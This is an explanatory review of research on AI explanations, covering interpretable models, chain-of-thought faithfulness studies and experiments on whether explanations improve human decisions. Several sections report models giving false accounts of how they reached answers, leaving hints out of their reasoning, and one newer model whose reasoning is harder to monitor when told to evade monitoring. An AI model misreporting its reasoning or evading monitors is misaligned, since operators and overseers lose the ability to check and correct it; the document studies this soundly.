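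Finally, complicated systems make mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS is an odd example of a learned black box, however, because experts designed it, and Rudin says its documentation suggests the model would be interpretable if the company published it. Publishing it would not prevent typing errors in a long questionnaire.

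Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies profit from secrecy. But she argues that an analyst's time is worth spending to avoid a flawed decision about someone's freedom or health. That is plausible for a bail tool used in thousands of cases. It is less clear for a hospital that would have to pay radiologists to label every concept in its archive, especially if doctors could use a more accurate black box in the meantime.

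Even where her argument succeeds, it provides a replay of the prediction rather than a justification for it. The three rules show a judge exactly why the model predicted an arrest, but not why a man of 20 should be a greater risk than a man of 21 with the same record. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline also gave doctors no reason for the rule itself. If such reasons exist, experts can add them to three rules much more easily than to a million parameters.

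Rudin proposes that regulators forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A hospital could then see how much accuracy it would give up by using a model its doctors can understand.

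## Explanations that language models write for their own answers

A language model can give reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences, without anyone drawing a causal graph or labelling concepts. A doctor who asks why a patient should get a lower dose will usually receive a reply that a colleague could have written. The model produces that reply as it produces any text, by predicting one token after another, and nothing in that process checks the stated reasons against the computation that led to the recommendation.

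Many researchers still treat such text as showing how the model works. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) examines 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. It estimates that 244 of them also treat the chain of thought as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher among medical papers, at 16 of 42.

### Which text the operator reads

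A language model takes its own earlier words as input, so a number it calculates in its chain of thought can determine the answer. When this happens, the text is part of the calculation, like the intermediate lines of a long multiplication, and reading it comes close to seeing how the model reached its answer.

Operators often don't see a model's written reasoning. Several developers show users only a summary of it, or the final answer with a few sentences of reasons. A summary is made from the reasoning, so it can't have influenced it, and it may leave out the step that mattered.

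If the doctor asks for an explanation after the model answers, she gets a reconstructed one, as Rex's users did, although here the same model writes both the answer and the explanation. The model can draw on the activations it computed while answering, but its usual training doesn't teach it to report on them. Its explanation can still be a sound justification for the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a way to judge how far a chain of thought is a replay. It looks at the route information takes from the question to the answer:

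```
faithful:    question → written reasoning → answer
unfaithful:  question ────────────────────→ answer
```

Suppose a model's reasoning includes the line "potassium is 2.9, which is low", and an engineer changes it to "potassium is 4.2, which is normal" before the model writes its answer. If the model still cuts the dose, it probably based its answer on the question and not on the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning of Claude models in this way in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the effect on the answers varied substantially between tasks.

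Such edits don't reveal what influenced the reasoning. If a doctor mentions that she suspects an overdose, the model may write one-sided reasoning in favour of that diagnosis. The answer could then depend on every line of that reasoning, even though none mentions her suspicion.

### Adding 36 and 59

The clearest comparison between a model's explanation and its computation comes from a simple sum. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two routes that run in parallel:

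```
rough size:   about 36 + about 60     →  sum is near 92  ┐

┼→  95
last digit:   ends in 6 + ends in 9   →  sum ends in 5   ┘
```

Neither route is enough by itself, but 95 is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model the same question in a conversation, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied with the method taught at school, saying it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). They also made a graph for the "95" in this conversation and found the same features as before, so being in a conversation had not made the model switch to carrying.

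The reply justifies the answer very well. Carrying is a valid method, the reply applies it correctly, and anyone can check the three small sums to confirm that the answer is 95 without trusting the model. But the reply is false as an account of how the model reached the answer, because the graph has no step that carries a 1. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. They say the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to add through adjustments to its parameters, and nothing required its explanations to match its way of adding.

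The graph could have missed a carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. But they have separate evidence that the last-digit route affects the model's output. The feature for a 6 plus a 9 is also active when the model writes the year 1995 to complete a citation of volume 36 of a journal. When they replaced this feature with the one for a 9 plus a 9, the model wrote 1998 instead.

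The model's false account of its steps could mislead someone deciding whether to trust it with longer sums. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but a rough estimate and a last digit don't determine the digits in between. For 4,836 + 2,759, an estimate of 7,600 and a final 5 fit both 7,595 and 7,605. The model may have other methods for such sums, but its explanation gives the user no reason to ask whether it does.

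An explanation written after the answer can also be accurate. In a medical example from the same study, the patient is 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and the model has to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chooses visual disturbances, then writes that the case strongly suggests pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph shows features for pre-eclampsia leading to that choice, although the word does not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about poor appetite, which fits a disorder of the gall bladder or bile ducts. A reader could not tell from the wording alone that this explanation is accurate and the earlier one about carrying the 1 is false.

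Reasoning written before the answer can also be unreliable, and sometimes it doesn't even justify the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares two calculations. For a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched internal features for the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted number to write steps that would lead there.

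If the hint is wrong, at least one of those steps must be wrong too. An analyst who includes her own estimate in the question may therefore get a derivation of that estimate even if the estimate is wrong.

### Hints the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can detect this kind of influence without looking inside the model. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to another answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young, they found that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed the models' answers without appearing in the reasoning.

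In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. Further training that rewarded the model for its final answers improved these rates modestly and then stopped helping.

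Young extended the experiment to 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to the option suggested by a written hint in 10,276 runs. Another model judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of those runs, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference between models.

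The kind of hint mattered more:

| What the hint claimed | Runs where the reasoning acknowledged relying on it |
| --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

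The two lowest rates are the most relevant to an operator because they involve remarks that doctors do make, unlike stolen answer keys. A doctor might write that a colleague suspects a virus, or that the model gave a different answer yesterday. If the model follows the colleague's suggestion but lists only medical reasons, the doctor may take its answer as an independent second opinion when it partly repeats the colleague's.

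These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Young also scored the same responses by searching for keywords first and asking a panel of models only about the unclear cases. This raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The keyword search counts any mention of a professor, even when the stated reasoning reaches the answer by other means. The professor hint moves from second lowest to highest under this method, so the ranking of the hints is also uncertain.

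Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, using keywords alone. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did.

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |

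Young takes the gap between the reasoning and the final answers as a sign that models systematically suppress mention of the hint. The gap could also arise because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an operator who sees only GPT-OSS-120B's final answer would not learn about the hint, even though the model had usually mentioned it in its reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes how researchers interpret these experiments. It argues that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since the steps it includes may also have contributed to the answer. The objection is fair, because every explanation leaves something out, but some omissions matter more to an operator than others. She can usually do without a minor step. If she isn't told that a stray remark changed the answer, she lacks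 her best reason to doubt it and will find it harder to reject if it is wrong.

### When the model has to write to get the answer

In a different reply, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but points out that the earlier hints were very easy. A model can use "the answer is A" at once, without writing anything down. If it has to work out what a hint means, it needs to do that work in the text, where readers are likely to see it.

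METR therefore gave three models maths problems that they had failed all ten times they tried, along with a clue to the answer. Some of the 131 clues took several steps to use. In one, a donkey has eaten 3 inches of a piece of pasta and 8 inches remain. According to an email, the answer to the maths problem is the pasta's original length plus 4. To use this clue, a model has to add 3 to 8 to get 11, then add 4 to get 15.

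METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning. Only three runs plausibly had reasoning that neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the hint experiments. In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and a model multiplies 8 by 2, adds 7 and reaches 23, but writes that it saw the numbers in a dream. METR counts this as faithful by this standard because the steps are there. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even on difficult clues.

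An operator would need to treat the two parts of that illustration differently. She can check the multiplication and addition, which did produce the answer, but she has been told nothing true about where the numbers came from. A medical equivalent would be like a correct dose calculation that uses the wrong patient's weight.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 model read the reasoning without seeing the clue and decide whether there had been one. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 3.8% of those that didn't. If one run in a hundred used a clue, about four in five of the flagged runs would be false alarms. METR acknowledges that the unusual prompt it used to make the models follow the clues may also have made them mention the clues more often.

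These results give operators a reason to put more weight on written steps in a long calculation than in a quick judgement. A model that recognises a disease from three symptoms may not need its chain of thought. The doctor can get some idea of this by asking for the answer alone. If the model gives the same answer, it probably didn't need the written reasoning. She can also start a new conversation and leave out her own suspicion. If the diagnosis changes, her suspicion may have influenced the first answer, as the hints did in the experiments.

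Newer models may also reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This finding is based largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring.

### Predicting the model's other answers

The StarCraft study tested explanations by asking people to predict the program's next move. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applies a similar test to language models and calls what it measures counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to a changed question. She can also say that the explanation doesn't allow a prediction. The paper scores explanations on generality, which concerns how wide a range of other questions they let her predict, and on precision:

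precision = correct predictions / predictions made

Suppose a model recommends a reduced dose for a 70-year-old with poor kidneys, and explains that poor kidneys clear the drug slowly. A doctor uses this explanation to predict four more answers:

| Changed patient | Her prediction | The model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70, healthy kidneys | full dose | reduced dose |
| 40, poor kidneys | reduced dose | full dose |
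| 40, healthy kidneys | full dose | full dose |
| 70, poor kidneys, also has asthma | reduced dose | reduced dose |

She makes four predictions and gets two right, so precision is 0.5. All four answers are consistent with a model that reduces the dose for older patients regardless of kidney function. "Because the patient is 70" would have been a worse medical reason, but she could have used it to predict every answer and to spot the problem with the second patient, who needs a reduced dose and doesn't get one.

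A doctor might predict some answers correctly without any explanation, because she knows medicine or because the changed question is almost the same as the original. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) allows for this by asking for predictions in two phases. The predictor first sees the original question, the answer and the changed question, and then sees the same material with the explanation added. The explanation's contribution is

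accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If the doctor predicted two of the four answers correctly with the explanation but would have predicted three without it, the explanation's contribution is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The reason about kidneys was medically sound, but it made her worse at predicting the model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two-phase design, with both human users and language models as predictors.

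That paper follows earlier work in treating simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, but the addition example shows that an explanation can help people predict a model's answers without being faithful. Someone who believes that Claude carries the 1 will predict 94 for 36 + 58. If Claude adds correctly, her prediction will be right even though she is wrong about its method. The test can expose a false account only if it includes changed questions on which the stated method and the real one give different answers.

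### Training models to describe themselves

If ordinary training doesn't teach a model to report on its own computation, developers could add training that does. This training needs examples of correct reports, which people can't write. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) got the examples from experiments on the model. In one task, they ran the model on a multiple-choice question with and without an added line such as "Hint: A", and recorded both answers. They then trained a copy of the model to state whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

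In another task, the researchers gave the model a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The trained copy had to state how this would affect the next word. They counted a report as correct only if it got both the change and the resulting answer right.

| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
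| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. After training, its score on the simpler task of predicting whether the answer would change at all rose from 44.4 to 87.0 out of 100. This gain is large, though smaller than the one in the table.

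Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B did better. They conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, meaning it can use information about them that another model can't use as well. They found a similar pattern when they trained models to describe what individual features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse than Llama-3.1-8B itself. However, two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as it did on features held back from training, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations and doesn't require being the same model.

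The training changes the copy but not the original, so strictly speaking the copy describes the model as it was before training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models on a fixed set of explanations while their behaviour drifted away from what those explanations described. The models' reports matched their new behaviour better than the fixed explanations did, although nobody had trained them on the change. This suggests that a model can learn to base its explanations on its current behaviour instead of just memorising old descriptions.

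Researchers disagree about whether fixed examples are suitable for training models to explain their answers. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds the examples in advance. For the sentence "I hate waking up early", which the model labels as negative, the method identifies "hate" as the word with the most influence on the label and trains the model to give that word as its reason. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that nobody can prepare correct explanations once and reuse them, because a faithful explanation depends on what the particular model does when its input changes, so it draws its training signal from such changes. It also reports that models trained on fixed examples struggled to put into words the factors they had correctly identified as influential.

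The result for hints is the most useful one for an operator, though the hints were plain labels such as "Hint: A" and the trained model was still wrong about one time in six. She could find out more reliably whether a hint changed the answer by deleting it and asking again. A model's own report helps more when she doesn't know what to delete, for instance when one line from a previous doctor in a 30-page patient record has influenced the diagnosis. If the model identifies that line and the diagnosis it would otherwise have given, she can remove the line and run the model again to check the report. Li and colleagues also recommend checking such reports against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

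## Whether explanations improve decisions

To test whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others, then compare how often each group decides correctly. Several early experiments with expert systems measured only whether people accepted the advice.

### Acceptance of expert systems' advice

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated auditing expert system that offered replays, justifications and strategy explanations. Explanations made the system's conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. We would expect this from Clancey's work, since a replay shows an auditor which rule the system applied but gives her no reason to believe the rule.

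The experiment doesn't show that the auditors' decisions improved. Ye and Johnson expect the same result in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. But in these fields an operator would also find it hardest to notice that a conclusion is wrong when its justification is convincing.

A larger experiment had a similar limitation. Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, gave 260 students a simulated system that matched products to manufacturing processes. Facts helped the students clarify things, replays helped them duplicate what the system did, and justifications led them to endorse it. Students who received justifications also rated the system easier to use, although the justifications did not affect ease of use. Their good opinion of the system had evidently influenced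 how they rated features that were no different. Everett also found that having to press a single key could affect whether someone looked at an explanation.

In an experiment reported in 2006, practising insolvency professionals, 64 partners or managers and 82 more junior staff, used a working expert system for a complex judgement task. Some explanations were available while they entered information, and others after the recommendation. People were more likely to follow the recommendation when the system offered explanations. The junior staff made more use of definitions and of the explanations available during input, while the senior staff preferred those that came afterwards. The more the senior staff used these later explanations, the more they followed the recommendation. The explanations may have persuaded them, or those who already agreed may have looked for supporting reasons.

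In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat reviewed experiments, mainly on systems of this kind, and concluded that well-designed explanations have improved people's performance and learning as well as their opinion of the system. People want an explanation when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, or when they lack a particular piece of knowledge, but they won't use one that takes too much effort to get. Gregor and Benbasat also expect a well-justified explanation to increase trust and agreement, which they count as a benefit, though it is one only if the advice is right.

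Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that people's explanations can make listeners agree even when the explanations are wrong. An auditor who considers why a conclusion might be true may therefore become more inclined to accept it, even if the reasons are bad.

### Highlighted words and visible formulas

Bansal and colleagues also found that, in every experiment on learned models they reviewed in detail, the model alone did better than people who received its recommendations with explanations. Many such experiments had seemed to show that explanations work, because people who received explained recommendations did better than people with no help. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87% of the time.

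They therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people online, and those who passed a screening test judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. For the reviews, the screen highlighted the words that LIME had picked out as most influencing the model. For the law school questions, people wrote the explanations. The comparison group saw the system's answer and its confidence, an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. Everyone found out after each review whether they were right, and they couldn't earn the largest bonuses by simply following the system.

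On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. When they also saw the highlighted words, the figure was 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations didn't significantly help on the other two tasks either.

These averages combine two opposite effects, since the explanations tended to raise accuracy when the system was right and lower it when the system was wrong. For example, if a review opens with praise but ends with a complaint, the system might wrongly label it positive and highlight the opening sentence, and a reader who stops there will miss the complaint.

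Highlighting the evidence for both labels might prevent this. Bansal and colleagues tried doing so only when the system's confidence was below its median. For the reviews, 7 of the 25 low-confidence answers were wrong, compared with 1 of the other 25. People agreed with the system less often when its confidence was low, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. On the law school questions, people who rejected the system's answer still had to find the right one among the others. The one high-confidence mistake in the reviews was also as hard to spot as before.

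Accuracy on the reviews didn't change significantly even when a researcher chose the highlighted phrases by hand, so poor explanations don't fully account for this result. People did like the help more with these explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% found the system useful with them, compared with 57% with confidence alone.

Rudin's alternative was to let people read the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports four experiments on this idea with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a simple formula that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight. All the groups saw the same prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference between their estimates came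 from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions more accurately than the other groups did. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula counts bathrooms without comparing them to bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who saw a black box. Rudin's point about COMPAS, that a judge who could read a model would see what it left out, implies that they should have corrected it more.

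This probably happened because the formula distracted them from the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note on the screen told some people that the apartment was unusual, which they could have noticed without knowing anything about the model. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

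The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and a judge who uses the same three rules every week might learn where the rules fail. But the result shows that making a model readable doesn't ensure its readers will notice an omission.

### Clinicians and image explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. The clinicians saw some cases without a model, three with a standard model, and three with a model the researchers had made systematically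 biased. About half also saw explanations in the form of images.

Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The models changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered about 2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. But even a 7.2-point gain would have left the clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no model.

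A faithful image explanation that marked the hospital's name would reveal the bias in the hypothetical pneumonia model described earlier. Many other biases would not show up like this. If a model diagnosed pneumonia too readily in old people, the explanation might mark only the lungs, where a doctor expects the evidence to be.

Such explanations add little when the model is already good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, researchers gave each of 118 people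 one of three kinds of explanation. The group with counterfactual explanations, which show how the image would have to change for the model to give a different answer, scored significantly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than the other two groups. But these scores were self-reported, and the participants were not medical experts.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., October 2024), which MIT Sloan (2024) announced as the first large meta-analysis of the question, pooled over 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed much larger gains. These results cover work with AI systems in general, with or without explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites another meta-analysis that looked at explanations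 specifically and found that a system's help improved performance, but that adding explanations to its predictions had no further effect.

### Written explanations

Language models can now write a fluent argument for any output, in place of coloured words or patches, but the first results give some reason for concern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a system's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Written explanations increased reliance overall, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive version also made people much slower. The comparison of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

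In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether tutors had effectively praised a student for solving a maths problem. Effective praise credits the student's effort and mentions what the student did, so "good job" would not count. GPT-4 supplied a judgement, which was right in 80% of the cases, and an explanation, which was a written reason, highlighted words or both.

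Written reasons made people accept more of GPT-4's correct judgements and also more of its incorrect ones, and accuracy did not change significantly. The tutors' accuracy was 70.3% with the judgement alone and 72.6% with a reason, and they would have reached 80% by accepting every judgement. Reasons also raised the tutors' average time per case from about 6 seconds to about 10. Highlighting took just as long but had no significant effect on what people accepted.

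People can also mistake a detail about the system's workings for evidence that it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with a system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some of them also saw what the system concluded from each source separately. Seeing the two conclusions agree made people follow the advice more, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether the conclusions agreed or not. Seeing them disagree made no difference to people's decisions.

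The experiment is a little unfair to its participants, because agreement between two sources is usually a good sign. Their failure to react to disagreement is more worrying, because disagreement was the only warning the display could give them.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports one case in which explanations failed to improve decisions and another in which they clearly succeeded. The first test used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Each of 27 people answered alone, then saw the system's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. Accuracy was 37.0% when people answered alone, 49.8% after they saw the system's answer, and 48.8% after they saw the explanation. The explanation made people more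 confident but not more accurate.

In a second experiment, 100 people in five groups worked on puzzles chosen so that the system was right 60% of the time. People working alone solved 24.6%. The groups with the system's help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. When the system was wrong, people who read a written explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who instead saw the system's probability for each possible answer. The difference between the groups narrowly missed significance.

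Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 other people law school questions and used ChatGPT-5 to generate the answers and explanations. The system was again right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer were right 48.5% of the time. Those who also read its explanation were right 72.5% of the time, more often than the system alone.

The gain came from both kinds of case, unlike in the tutoring experiment:

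| Task and participants | Right when the system was right: answer only → written explanation | Right when the system was wrong: answer only → written explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging praise, trained tutors | 79.4% → 84.4% | 34.0% → 25.0% |
| Judging praise, other people | 86.6% → 88.5% | 24.5% → 20.3% |
| Law school questions | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

In the first two rows, the explanation made people more likely to choose the system's answer, right or wrong. In the third, it also helped them find the right answer when the system was wrong, which a merely persuasive explanation could not have done.

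The experiment was small, with 20 people in each group and ten questions per person. It had no unaided group, so nobody can tell whether the people who saw only the answer were unusually weak at the task. They scored below the system they were consulting, which is a little suspicious. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from errors, which may be a copying mistake. The 24-point difference is large, but someone should repeat the experiment before designers depend on the result.

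The other major success involves practising specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One of four groups worked without a model. The other three each received a different kind of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with almost no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

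Doctors who saw the model's chain of thought were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than unaided doctors, 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

Radiologists rejected more of the model's errors when it showed its chain of thought than when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, but no more than when it gave only a diagnosis. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the list still followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. They followed a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases with the chain of thought and in 25% to 31% with the plain diagnosis. With the chain of thought, they accepted 91% to 94% of correct diagnoses, compared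 with 81% to 90% with the plain diagnosis.

The groups also received advice of different quality. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. If nine radiologists in ten accepted the one extra correct diagnosis in every 20 cases, and would otherwise have missed it, this alone would raise accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Among cases where every version of the advice was right or every version was wrong, the chain of thought had no significant effect. The researchers object that this restriction excludes the cases where the model's help mattered most. In a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, the chain of thought still had an advantage.

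The experiment is good evidence that radiologists do better with this form of advice as a whole, but weaker evidence that reading the reasons causes the improvement. A hospital choosing how to set up a system may care only whether the advice as a whole helps. However, the model alone was more accurate than any of the four groups.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players, who had more at stake than most online participants. They competed in teams and chose their AI teammates from 16 systems that various people had built for the tournament. For some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and could change its answer. The records cover 1,440 such decisions.

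Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Nobody assigned the explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may have been better overall. But the finding is consistent with the success with law school questions, because a player can compare a cited clue with the question and see whether the answer fits it.

The players were worse at judging which explanations to trust. Coherent reasoning and a correct interpretation of the question were signs that a system was right, but quotations and superficial similarity to the question influenced players more, and a wrong explanation can have both.

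Two earlier experiments cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also suggest that explanations can help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. In one, scores for the importance of each feature led people to adopt more correct advice without making them worse at overriding incorrect advice. In the other, inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong outputs in particular. Readers can notice a contradiction even if they don't know the subject well.

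### Why the results differ

The puzzles and the law school questions suggest that the effect of an explanation depends on the task. An explanation of a law school answer is an argument about a short text, so the reader can check it against that text. Checking a written explanation of a pattern of shapes requires much of the work of solving the puzzle.

But the kind of task can't be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used law school questions and found no benefit. The difference seems unlikely to arise from their showing the comparison group the system's confidence, which might have helped as much as an explanation. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the group who saw probabilities was right only 47.0% of the time. Cohen and colleagues also reused the explanations that people had written for the earlier experiment, and the group who read those was right 55.5% of the time.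 ChatGPT-5's explanations therefore seem to have contained something the older ones lacked. The older ones were at most two sentences long, so they may have given readers less to check.

Expertise has less consistent effects. In the tutoring experiment, trained tutors rejected more of GPT-4's advice than other people did, whether it was right or wrong, and ended up less accurate overall. The tutors had more tutoring experience, and perhaps more confidence, but they were no better at this task. Without GPT-4, they were right 69.6% of the time and the others 71.4%, which is not a significant difference. The result therefore doesn't show that experts are too proud to take advice.

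People benefit more from explanations when they can solve the particular case themselves. On the book reviews, people working alone would have correctly judged most of the cases the system got wrong. Highlighting the words behind a wrong answer raised accuracy by 5% there, but not on the beer reviews or law school questions. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw some obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the system less. In the radiology experiment, specialists who diagnosed cases from their own field also did better with a chain of thought than without a model.

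Skill can also make people too attached to their first answer. When a trivia team was wrong and one of its two AI systems agreed with it, the team missed the other system's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were particularly prone to this. To accept the correct system's explanation, a team had to go against both its own judgement and a second system that seemed to confirm it.

The third factor is whether the system is better than the person. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and systems together did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the system alone when the system was better. This is because, as the earlier arithmetic shows, an operator has to be more discerning to improve on a more accurate system. A person who is much worse at the task than the system will often reject its right answers and be unable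 to correct its wrong ones.

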